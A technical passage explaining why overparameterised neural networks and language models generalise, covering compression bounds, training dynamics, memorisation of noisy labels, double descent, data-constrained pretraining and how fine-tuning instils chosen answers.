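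Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens as data points, which gave them far more data. This let them use ordinary models of up to 70 billion parameters, with each weight rounded to between 2 and 4 bits. Their guarantee concerns how well the model would predict if the next token after each context in the training text were drawn again, so it doesn't cover new contexts. They also found that compression destroyed a model's memory of particular facts sooner than its ability to recognise patterns, as we would expect if patterns take fewer bits to store.

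*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies a sharper version of this guarantee to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In its illustrative calculation, each weight takes 3 bits, so the model contains 0.15 bits for every training token. The average loss on redrawn tokens can exceed the training loss by at most about 2.6 bits. The training loss is about 2.9 bits, so the loss on redrawn tokens is guaranteed to be at most about 5.5 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The real gap is much smaller than the guarantee allows. For Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, the guarantees improved as the models grew.

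Although a fine-tuned model has far more parameters than training examples, only its change from the original model has to be compressed, because the original was fixed before fine-tuning began. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a model with an ordinary adapter. They then trained a second model to imitate it, using an adapter that can be as small as a single adjustable number. The guarantee depends only on the second model, so the size of the first adapter doesn't affect it.

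Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems from the same source as the training problems was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses another bound from the same family for language models that act as judges.

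These guarantees answer the objection that a network able to memorise anything can't be trusted on new examples. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees don't explain why training finds compressible solutions when it could have found others. To explain that, we have to look at how the errors change during training.

### Why gradient descent finds a fit

The mathematics is simplest for a linear model. Let each row of a table X contain the numbers that describe one example, and let w be the list of weights, so that the model's outputs are Xw. If y is the list of targets, the errors are r = Xw − y. When gradient descent reduces half the sum of the squared errors in very small steps, the weights change at the rate dw/dt = −Xᵀr. The errors therefore change at the rate

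dr/dt = X dw/dt = −XXᵀr = −Kr

The matrix K = XXᵀ has one row and one column for each example. Each entry measures how much correcting the output for one example changes the output for another. K doesn't depend on the targets, which affect only the errors at the start of training.

Each *eigenvector* of K is a combination of errors that shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is its *eigenvalue*. Any list of errors is a sum of these combinations, so if no eigenvalue is zero, all the errors eventually disappear, whatever the targets were. This is why gradient descent can fit random labels as well as true ones.

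The eigenvalues do affect how long it takes. Suppose that there are two training photographs, both of frogs and very similar, and that

K = [0.505  0.495; 0.495  0.505]

Correcting the output for one photograph then moves the output for the other almost as far in the same direction. If both have the target +1, the errors start equal and shrink together with eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If one has the wrong target −1, the errors start opposite and the two corrections nearly cancel, so the errors shrink with eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. Reducing an error to 1 per cent of its initial size takes ln(100)/λ units of time, where λ is the eigenvalue. This is about 4.6 units for the matching labels and 460 for the conflicting ones.

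If the two photographs were identical, all four entries would be 0.5 and the smaller eigenvalue would be zero, so training could never fit the conflicting labels.

In a larger dataset, a pattern that many examples share tends to have a large eigenvalue, because training on each example also helps to correct the errors on the others. Random labels spread the errors over all the combinations, including those that training corrects slowly, which fits the longer training times that Zhang and colleagues observed. The quicker start on noise images also fits, because these images have little in common and correcting the error on one hardly affects the others.

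A neural network's outputs are nonlinear in its weights, but a linear approximation works for small weight changes, so the same equation holds with a different K. Each entry of this K compares how two outputs respond to small changes in every weight. The approximation is best for very wide networks, whose individual weights hardly move during training. In ordinary networks K itself changes, so the equation explains why networks tend to learn patterns first but doesn't predict exact training times.

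Zhang and colleagues also calculated the end point of training directly for a linear model, by solving Kα = y for α and setting the weights to w = Xᵀα. For a standard collection of handwritten digits, this took less than three minutes on a workstation. Without any regularisation, the resulting model fitted every training label and got only 1.2 per cent of the test digits wrong. The same calculation would have fitted any other training labels exactly.

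### Patterns before noise

If patterns have large eigenvalues, a network trained on a mixture of correct and random labels should learn the correct ones first. Soon after the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues observed this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in two image collections with random ones. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked while the networks still got many training labels wrong, then declined as they memorised the rest.

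They also trained a network 100 times from different starting points, for one pass over the data each time. With real data, it got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, the differences between images were no larger than chance would produce. A network that stored examples one by one would have got all the real images right about equally often. Adding noise images to a dataset lengthened training much more than adding real ones did, since each noise image was something new to store.

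Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary amounts of regularisation don't prevent a network from fitting random labels. Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths and showed that regularisation can at least delay this fitting. In their experiments, dropout greatly slowed the memorising of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order in small language models that learned to add. They trained a transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, and gave 5 per cent of the sums an answer in which every digit was wrong. For 3012 + 2473, the target might be 7143 instead of 5485. They focused on the first digit of the answer.

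By step 4,000, the model gave the correct result for nearly all the sums with wrong targets, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong targets. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

The model also still computed the correct answers to the sums whose wrong answers it had memorised. Du and colleagues converted each layer's contents into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. At an intermediate layer, the prediction was the correct first digit for about 50 per cent of the mislabelled sums and the wrong target digit for about 10 per cent. At the final layer, the correct digit had disappeared and the prediction was the wrong target digit in nearly every case.

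In a second task, models had to combine two facts about invented people, such as who someone's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. Removing information about the mentor from a model's internal state also damaged its recall of memorised wrong answers, although the model didn't strictly need that information to recall them. In these small models, training on a few wrong answers added exceptions to a general method without replacing it.

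Networks don't always learn patterns before they memorise examples. Du and colleagues mention *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only much later. They also kept the share of wrong answers between 2 and 10 per cent, and expect generalisation to collapse if that share becomes high enough.

### Where training falls short of capacity

The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments had between 24 and 35 weights for every photograph, so training didn't have to use the weights efficiently to fit the labels. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of images at which training fails. They trained each network on a small number of images, and if it fitted all of them, they started again with more. When a network failed, they tried three more times from different starting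 points. They also checked that training had finished, so they wouldn't mistake a run that ended too early for a lack of capacity.

Standard training fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than the networks had parameters, in tests on a collection of 20 million artificial images in ten classes. The number of images fitted grew roughly in proportion to network size. Networks with 8-bit weights fitted about one random label for every four parameters. With ten classes, this is about 0.8 bits per parameter, close to the figure Song and Ye measured on small transformers.

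Networks could fit more images when the labels were correct than when they were random. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, could fit more images with correct labels than they had parameters, but fully connected networks could not. The larger a network's increase from random to correct labels, the smaller the gap between its training and test accuracy tended to be. The correlation was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

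SGD fitted more images than a version of gradient descent that uses the whole dataset for every step when the labels were correct, but not when they were random. We therefore can't predict exactly when a network will fit its data from the number of parameters alone, although a network with 24 parameters for every label almost certainly will.

Gradient descent cannot learn some rules that a small network could represent. In the standard example, *parity*, each string of 50 zeros and ones is labeled by whether it has an odd number of ones in the same 25 secret positions. A small network with the right weights can compute this label, and about 50 to 60 examples are enough to work out the positions by solving a system of equations.

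The same examples are almost no use to gradient descent. A guess with 24 of the 25 positions right still matches the labels only half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Small improvements to the weights therefore don't lower the loss noticeably, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust them.

A large network can still memorise 1,000 of these strings with their labels, just as it can memorise random labels, without learning the rule. It will then get about half of all new strings right. Networks can learn the rule if the trainer chooses only two or three secret positions, or adds the running result after each position to the training examples. The way examples are presented can therefore determine whether a network learns the rule or only memorises the answers.

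### Answers that reinforcement learning rarely finds

In all these experiments, the network received the target for every example. Reinforcement learning only rewards answers that the model itself has sampled, and Tan and colleagues measured how much this changes what an adapter stores. They trained the same type of adapter, with 2.2 million weights, on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Both methods made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts. With GRPO, the model sampled eight answers to each prompt on every pass, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it began with the target and 0 otherwise.

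Most prompts contained a short personnel record and asked for one item from it, so the model could copy the answer. Tan and colleagues mixed in questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared only as training targets. Some of these answers were random two-digit codes (6.6 bits each), and others were random eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each).

Both methods reached 100 per cent accuracy on new records. SFT stored 92 per cent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of the bits in the eight-digit ones, while RL stored none of either. With SFT, the adapter stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit secret that appeared four times in the training set. Eight-digit secrets needed more repetition. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit secret after one appearance and 23.8 after sixteen.

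The model never sampled a correct eight-digit number during RL, which isn't surprising with about 90 million possibilities. It occasionally sampled the correct two-digit codes. For each code that appeared 64 times in the training set, it produced 1,536 answers, of which between 0 and 10 were correct. The codes it sampled most often became slightly more probable, but not enough to count as stored.

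RL has difficulty teaching rare answers because the model has to sample an answer before it can earn the reward. If the whole code is treated as a single choice to which the model gives probability p, each SFT step raises the correct code's score in proportion to 1 − p. In the simplest form of RL, the average increase is proportional to p(1 − p). The original model gave these codes a probability of around 1 in 550, so these factors were about 0.998 for SFT and 0.002 for RL. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, but it still provides no training signal for a code when all eight sampled answers are wrong.

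RL does store answers that the model samples often. On three-digit addition, the original model was right 77 per cent of the time, and SFT and RL each raised this to about 94 per cent. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training sums, and RL stored about 57.

Tan and colleagues tested one small model and rewarded only exact matches, and they note that longer training or a different reward might let RL store more. For example, a reward for each correct digit would let the model find an eight-digit number one digit at a time. Training a chatbot to deny being conscious is easier, because most chatbots already answer "No" some of the time and RL can reward that answer. RL should also be able to teach a model the answers to a multiple-choice test, because a model that guesses among four options picks the right one about a quarter of the time.

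## Bias, variance and double descent

Statisticians usually cite the bias-variance trade-off to justify the textbook warning against very flexible models. The term refers to an algebraic identity, which always holds, but also to a prediction about what happens as models grow, which is often wrong.

### The algebra and the trade-off

Suppose that the correct output for an input x is f(x), and that the labels we observe are y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². The training set D is a random sample, and a different sample would have produced a different model. Let h_D(x) be the prediction of the model trained on D, and let h̄(x) be the average prediction over all the training sets of that size that we might have drawn. On a fresh label, the error is

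h_D(x) − y = [h_D(x) − h̄(x)] + [h̄(x) − f(x)] − ε

We then square this and average it over the training sets and the noise. The cross-terms disappear, because h_D(x) − h̄(x) and ε both average zero and don't depend on each other, while h̄(x) − f(x) is a constant. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [h̄(x) − f(x)]² + average of [h_D(x) − h̄(x)]²

No model can remove the noise, σ². The *bias* is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and the *variance* is the spread of the predictions around their average. Suppose the correct value is 10, and half of all training sets lead to a prediction of 12 and the other half to 14. The average prediction is 13, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 1. The squared errors are 4 and 16, and their average is 10, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

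The trade-off is the further claim that a more flexible model has less bias but more variance, so that test error first falls and then rises, in a U shape. Geman and colleagues made this claim about neural networks in 1992: "The price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." The algebra doesn't imply a trade-off. Adding a random number to every prediction raises the variance without lowering the bias, and averaging several models trained on separate samples lowers the variance without changing the bias. How the two terms change as a network grows therefore has to be measured.

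The bias-variance decomposition and the trade-off both concern error on new data, so neither limits what training can fit. At a training input, a model that interpolates outputs the label it received, which is the true value f(x) plus noise ε. If we redraw the label, the output changes by the same amount, so at that input the model has no bias and its variance is σ², the variance of the noise. High variance here means that the model follows whatever labels it gets, which is what a developer needs in order to teach it chosen answers. If fitting those labels increases the model's error, it does so on other inputs.

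### A case that can be solved exactly

Linear regression shows how large the increase in test error can be. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) calculated the test error of a linear model with p weights and n training examples when both numbers are large. In their simplest case, the p features are independent with variance 1, and the target is a weighted sum of all of them plus noise. In the example used here, the noise has variance 1 and the squares of the true weights add up to 5, so the signal is five times as strong as the noise.

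With fewer weights than examples, there is a single best fit. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit every target exactly, and the method takes the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This is the *minimum-norm* solution. Gradient descent arrives at it automatically if all the weights start at zero. Writing g for p/n, the number of parameters per example, the excess error (the expected squared error minus the noise) is

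- g/(1 − g) when g is below 1
- 5(1 − 1/g) + 1/(g − 1) when g is above 1

In the second formula, 5(1 − 1/g) is the squared bias and 1/(g − 1) is the variance. Below the threshold there is only variance.

| Parameters per example (g) | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
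| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

Once g reaches 1, the training error is zero for any targets, because n independent equations with at least n unknowns always have a solution. The test error peaks at this interpolation threshold and falls again as g increases further, even though the training error stays at zero.

For example, suppose that two training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and that their targets, 0 and 1, differ only because of noise. A linear model with two weights can fit both targets exactly only with weights of −10 and 10, because a difference of 0.1 between the inputs has to produce a difference of 1 between the outputs. For a new input (1, 2), this model predicts 10. Now suppose that each input has a third number, 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The minimum-norm fit then has weights of roughly 0.23, 0.26 and −0.49. It still matches both targets,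 but it predicts about 0.3 for the input (1, 2, 1) and about 1.2 for (1, 2, −1). The extra feature makes the two training inputs easier to tell apart, so the model can fit the noise with small weights.

The bias grows because n examples determine the weights along only n of the p possible directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. At g = 10, the model therefore recovers only a tenth of the signal. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5, only slightly more than this model's.

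In this example, the second descent reaches its lowest point, about 3.5, near g = 1.8. Small models, with g below about 0.78, all do better than that. The example unfairly favors small models, though, because they already include every feature that matters.

Hastie and colleagues describe two changes that can put the best model past the threshold. One is to let small models miss part of the signal. Suppose the missing share is 1/(1 + g), which shrinks as we add features. The excess error is then 7.7 at g = 0.5, 6.0 at g = 2 and 4.6 at g = 5. Every model with fewer parameters than examples now does worse than always predicting zero, and the best model has about five parameters per example.

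The other change is to make all the features noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities, as thousands of pixels in a photograph might reflect a few facts about the object in it. Each added feature helps average out the noise in the others, so the error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest for the largest models. Neural networks seem closer to this case than to the case of independent features.

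The peak also depends on how we fit the model. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large weights, so the model no longer fits the training data exactly. With independent features, Hastie and colleagues proved that a well-chosen penalty gives a lower test error than the minimum-norm solution at every value of g. When small models miss part of the signal, the penalised model's test error is lowest around g = 1, where the unpenalised model's error peaks.

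### The second descent in trained networks

Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent* and also found it in models other than linear regression. In one experiment, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a network whose first layer was random and fixed. They trained only the weights on that layer's outputs, called random features. With as many features as images, the network fitted the training set but classified new digits very poorly. With many more features, it did better than the best network with fewer features than images. A version with infinitely many features, which they computed indirectly, did best.

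They explain the second descent by the size of the weights, as in the regression example. They drew a curve through ten points with 40 random hinge units and again with 4,000. The larger network's curve was visibly smoother, and its weights, after adjusting for the number of units, were less than a quarter as large. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, including with smoother curves. It does better only if training tends to find these curves and the true pattern is smooth. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the effect to a well-chosen *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some solutions that fit the data rather than others.

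Nakkiran and colleagues extended these experiments to modern image networks in 2019. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026), the peak appeared when they varied the width of the network, the length of training or the amount of data, and wrong labels made it higher. It occurred roughly where the number of examples the training procedure could fit equalled the number in the training set. In the regression formula, the variance past the threshold is proportional to the noise variance, which suggests why wrong labels matter. Cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 reduces the variance at g = 1.1 from 10 to 1.

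To test the trade-off, researchers have to train many networks on different samples and measure bias and variance separately. Neal and colleagues did this with fully connected networks in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), which builds on that work, reports that bias and variance can both fall as a network gets wider, contrary to what Geman and colleagues claimed. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that bias fell steadily with width in deep image networks, while variance rose and then fell.

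The sum of a falling squared bias and a hump-shaped variance can take several shapes. Suppose the squared bias at four widths is 9, 4, 2 and 1, and the variance is 1, 2, 6 and 1. The total is 10, 6, 8 and 2, which is double descent. If the variance only reaches 3 at its highest, the total is 10, 6, 5 and 2, which falls steadily even though the variance still rises and then falls. With a large enough hump, the total rises from the start before it falls. This is probably why some experimenters see double descent and others, with cleaner data, see only steady improvement.

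If variance causes the peak, averaging many models should flatten it. Cheng and Spiegel tested this on CIFAR-10 with five-layer networks of different widths, after replacing 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. Individual networks showed the usual peak. They then trained eight more networks at each width, adding random noise to every training step and pulling the weights towards zero, and averaged their class probabilities. The averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

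With entirely random labels, there is nothing to learn, so the best possible prediction is 10 per cent for every class, which gives a loss of 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Near the threshold, an individual network had a loss of 8.66 nats on newly drawn random labels, because it made confident predictions about labels that were pure chance. The average of the specially trained networks had a loss of 2.30. Averaging accounts for only part of this improvement, since the special training method also discourages large weights, but averaging ordinary networks helped too. With 20 per cent random labels, averaging at least 32 networks removed the rise in error before the peak. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks did not remove it.

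### When fitting the noise does harm

Double descent describes how test error changes with model size. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) instead considers how much fitting wrong labels exactly harms a model of a given size. It classifies the harm by what happens to test error as the training set grows while a fixed share of its labels stays wrong.

- *Benign* overfitting does no lasting harm: the test error approaches the lowest that any model could achieve.
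- *Tempered* overfitting does limited harm, so the test error settles above the lowest possible but stays well short of useless.
- *Catastrophic* overfitting ruins the model's predictions on new data.

A simple case of tempered overfitting is a program that answers every new question with the label of the most similar training example. It fits its training set perfectly. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, it answers about 20 per cent of new questions wrongly, however much data it has, because it repeats each wrong label for the new questions closest to that example.

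The regression example shows how benign overfitting works: a model can fit a wrong label with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. Suppose that a label is too high by 1, and that the model has one useful feature and 100 useless ones, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. The minimum-norm correction changes each of the 101 weights by about 0.01. On the training example, the effects of these changes all have the same sign and add up to 1. On a new input, the useless features have different signs, so the effects mostly cancel and the prediction moves by only about 0.1. With 10,000 useless features, it would move by about 0.01.

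The same dilution can also weaken what the model learns from correct labels, which is why the bias in the table grows to 4.5. Overfitting is benign only if the useful features vary much more than the useless ones, so that the model picks up the signal before it spreads the rest across the useless features. The term comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that such cases are special, because if the true relationship isn't exactly linear, the minimum-norm solution generally doesn't approach the best linear prediction, however much data there is.

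*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* finds that deep networks in practice are mostly tempered. This agrees with the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The small language models that learned to add despite 5 per cent wrong answers were closer to the benign case. If a developer teaches a model some false answers, the damage elsewhere therefore depends on how many there are and how easily the model can separate them from everything else. An exact fit to the training data does not by itself determine the amount of damage.

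More parameters can make an image generator's results worse. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, on between 512 and 8,192 small photographs of faces. Each photograph appeared with several different noise patterns, and the model had to predict the noise.

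The test error peaked and then fell a second time, but it settled above its earlier minimum. Beyond the peak, the variance fell, as it does in regression, while the bias kept growing. This happens because a model that has seen every training photograph under very many noise patterns can best lower its training loss by turning any noisy picture into a copy of one of those photographs. Training finds a smooth, accurate solution that does this.

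In the simplified version that Urfin and colleagues could solve exactly, the error starts to rise when there are about as many parameters as photographs. It peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of photographs multiplied by the number of noise patterns used for each. Standard diffusion models train on about 2,000 noise patterns per photograph, so they stay where the error is rising and never reach the second descent. Large models still gave the best results of all when the researchers stopped training early enough.

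### Is double descent really new?

Several statisticians and machine-learning researchers accept these measurements but deny that they overturn the bias-variance trade-off. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments on methods other than neural networks, and they argue that the double descent curve joins the results of two different experiments.

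Curth and colleagues' clearest example is decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions until each reaches a "leaf" with a prediction. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in one tree. Once the tree fitted the training set, it could grow no further, so they added more full-grown trees and averaged their predictions. They plotted error against the total number of leaves throughout. Curth and colleagues instead varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave an ordinary U-shaped or levelling error curve, while adding trees of a fixed size lowered the error. They could move the peak, or remove it, by switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a different point.

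The switch also happens in linear regression, but it is harder to see because there seems to be only one way to add parameters. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to first compressing the p features into n combinations without using the targets, then fitting n weights to these combinations. Extra features improve the combinations but leave the number of fitted weights at n. Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks, some well past the threshold, by alternating between fitting more combinations and adding more features.

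They then replaced the raw parameter count with an *effective* number of parameters, which measures how heavily predictions on new inputs depend on individual training labels. When error is plotted against this number, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression become the familiar U shape. The table above shows why this is plausible. Because the noise variance is 1, the variance column also equals the sum of the squared weights that a typical prediction puts on the training labels. It falls from 10 at g = 1.1 to 0.11 at g = 10, so the larger model depends less on any one label. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports the same pattern in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training data but fell on the test data.

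Curth and colleagues also explain why statisticians didn't notice the second descent earlier. Much of the classical theory concerns how well a model predicts new labels for the same inputs it was trained on. An interpolating model's expected squared error in that setting is always 2σ², however many parameters it has, because both the training label it reproduces and the new label contain noise.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that theories from decades ago already account for double descent and benign overfitting. His main example is the high-degree polynomial, the textbooks' own illustration of overfitting. He takes a polynomial of degree 150 and adds a penalty that grows with the power of x, for example

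total loss = loss on the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

where wⱼ is the weight on x to the power j. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest fit is a straight line, and the other 149 powers go almost unused. If the data are complicated, the polynomial uses more of them, and it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*: the model can represent anything, but it favours simple solutions. In his tests on three kinds of data, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the number of examples.

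The older theories he means are the compression-based guarantees, which depend on the solution that training found. He also points to *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) computed it from training data alone and found that it closely follows test performance among models that fit their training set.

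These objections correct the popular claim that large models are exempt from the laws of statistics, but they don't change the practical finding that we can't tell from the number of parameters whether a model will do well on new data. For a neural network, one usually has to train the model before calculating the alternative measures, so they are better for explaining a result than for predicting it. None of the critics disputes that these models can fit any targets, and Wilson's penalised polynomial is designed to do so.

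### Language models and scarce data

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent generally doesn't appear in plots of language models' loss against their size. They suggest that regularisation, including early stopping, hides it. A simpler additional reason is that a model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter is far from the interpolation threshold, where the peak in loss would occur.

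Morris and colleagues found double descent in small language models by keeping the model the same and varying the amount of data. The regression formula predicts that a model with 100 weights will have an excess error of 3.5 with 50 examples, 9.5 with 90, and 1 with 200. More data can therefore make a model worse for a while, by bringing it closer to the threshold from the side where it has more weights than examples.

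For a language model, Morris and colleagues located the threshold in bits, using the capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter they had measured with random strings. They trained models on different numbers of 64-token passages from the web. Test performance got worse as the information in the passages approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the information exceeded it. The change came at around 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the model. One model with 6.9 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits. Divided among the tokens in 100,000 passages, that is about 4 bits per token, which is roughly what it takes to encode ordinary text with a good language model.

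They suggest this may be because a model with no room left to store passages separately has to use what the passages have in common. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it does suggest that a language model can do badly on new text because it has enough room to memorise its training text.

The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had more than enough capacity to store the whole text. At roughly 5 bits per token, the text contains about a billion bits, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters can store about five billion. With the usual settings, this model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, and tuning the learning rate and the number of passes for each size didn't change that. Both models are large enough to store the whole text, so a second descent should have favoured the larger one. However, the tuned runs probably stopped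 well short of an exact fit, and the theory doesn't directly apply to such runs.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, as ridge regression suggests. The standard value is 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one with 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards a limit of 3.43 nats per token for an infinitely large model.

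Averaging models worked better than adding parameters. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters, trained separately on the same text, gave a lower loss than the limit for a single model of any size. For large groups, the best results came from models trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data, so each overfitted more than the best single model did. We would expect this if much of the damage from overfitting is variance, which averaging reduces. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match their best combination of large models and averaging. They also trained one model of 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

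Two groups have since followed up this work. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same text. They found that a simple formula describes the loss from overfitting fairly well:

extra loss = P × R × N/U

Here N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a constant that depends on the training method. More complicated versions, in which the damage grows faster with each pass, fit even better.

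The formula helps to explain why some researchers see overfitting and others don't. Huang and colleagues saw none after four passes with 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, so R × N/U was 0.24. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens, R × N/U is 49, about 200 times as high. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70 per cent.

Lovelace and colleagues' formula also gives larger models and fewer passes than the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the optimum is 700 million parameters and ten passes under the Chinchilla formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under theirs. They trained both models, and the larger one had the lower loss, 2.88 nats against 3.02, although it had more than four parameters for every token of text.

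Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on only 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, tuning the training with much stronger weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 nats. They then added a second task, predicting the next token with some earlier tokens randomly hidden, which makes it harder for the model to identify a passage by its unusual details and reproduce the rest. The gain was small but grew with model size, from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, hiding part of the text helps as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

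## Training a language model to state a chosen answer

Fine-tuning on a short list of answers is an extreme case of training on scarce data. Whether the model also gives those answers to prompts outside the training data depends on how the training step works.

### How fine-tuning raises the probability of an answer

Suppose that a model reads "Are you conscious?" and gives a probability of 0.7 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and 0.1 to all other tokens together. If the target is "No", one step of supervised fine-tuning pushes the score of each token j in proportion to

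tⱼ − pⱼ

where pⱼ is the token's current probability, and tⱼ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The push on "No" is therefore +0.8 and the push on "Yes" is −0.7. As "No" approaches certainty, both fade to zero. For a longer answer, training does the same at each token, given the correct tokens before it. Every token has to become very probable, because if ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole answer only about a third of the time.

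Training can't adjust the scores directly, though. It changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. In the simplest case only the last layer changes, and the score of "No" is w·h(x), where h(x) is the list of numbers that represents the prompt x inside the network. A training step adds a multiple of h(x) to w, so for a different prompt x′ the score of "No" changes by

η(1 − p) h(x)·h(x′)

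where η is the step size and p is the probability of "No" on the trained prompt. Suppose that h(x) has length 1. A paraphrase with an overlap h(x)·h(x′) of 0.9 then gets 90 per cent of the push, and a question about taxes with an overlap of 0.1 gets 10 per cent. Real fine-tuning changes many layers, but these overlaps play the same part as the entries of the matrix K in the random-label experiments.

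The developer chooses the prompts and the answers, but the overlaps come mostly from earlier training. A thousand questions about consciousness, all answered "No", also fit the rule "answer No to every yes-or-no question". Only examples with other answers can exclude that rule.

Training should carry over most easily to paraphrases, because they overlap most with the trained prompts. Answering a question that reverses a trained statement requires different tokens, whose scores the training hardly changed. To answer a question about an implication, such as whether it would be cruel to switch the model off, the model has to combine the trained answer with other knowledge. A challenge such as "You were only trained to say that" adds text to the prompt, which may cause the model to return to its old answer.

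### Facts that work only in the trained wording

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example of training that stores a fact in only one direction. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Training had raised the scores of the title's tokens after the name, but not those of the name's tokens after the title. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

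The reversal curse still matters when training on single statements, but it can be avoided. Berglund and colleagues noted that models can answer the reversed question when the statement is in the prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, and these models did far better on reversed questions.

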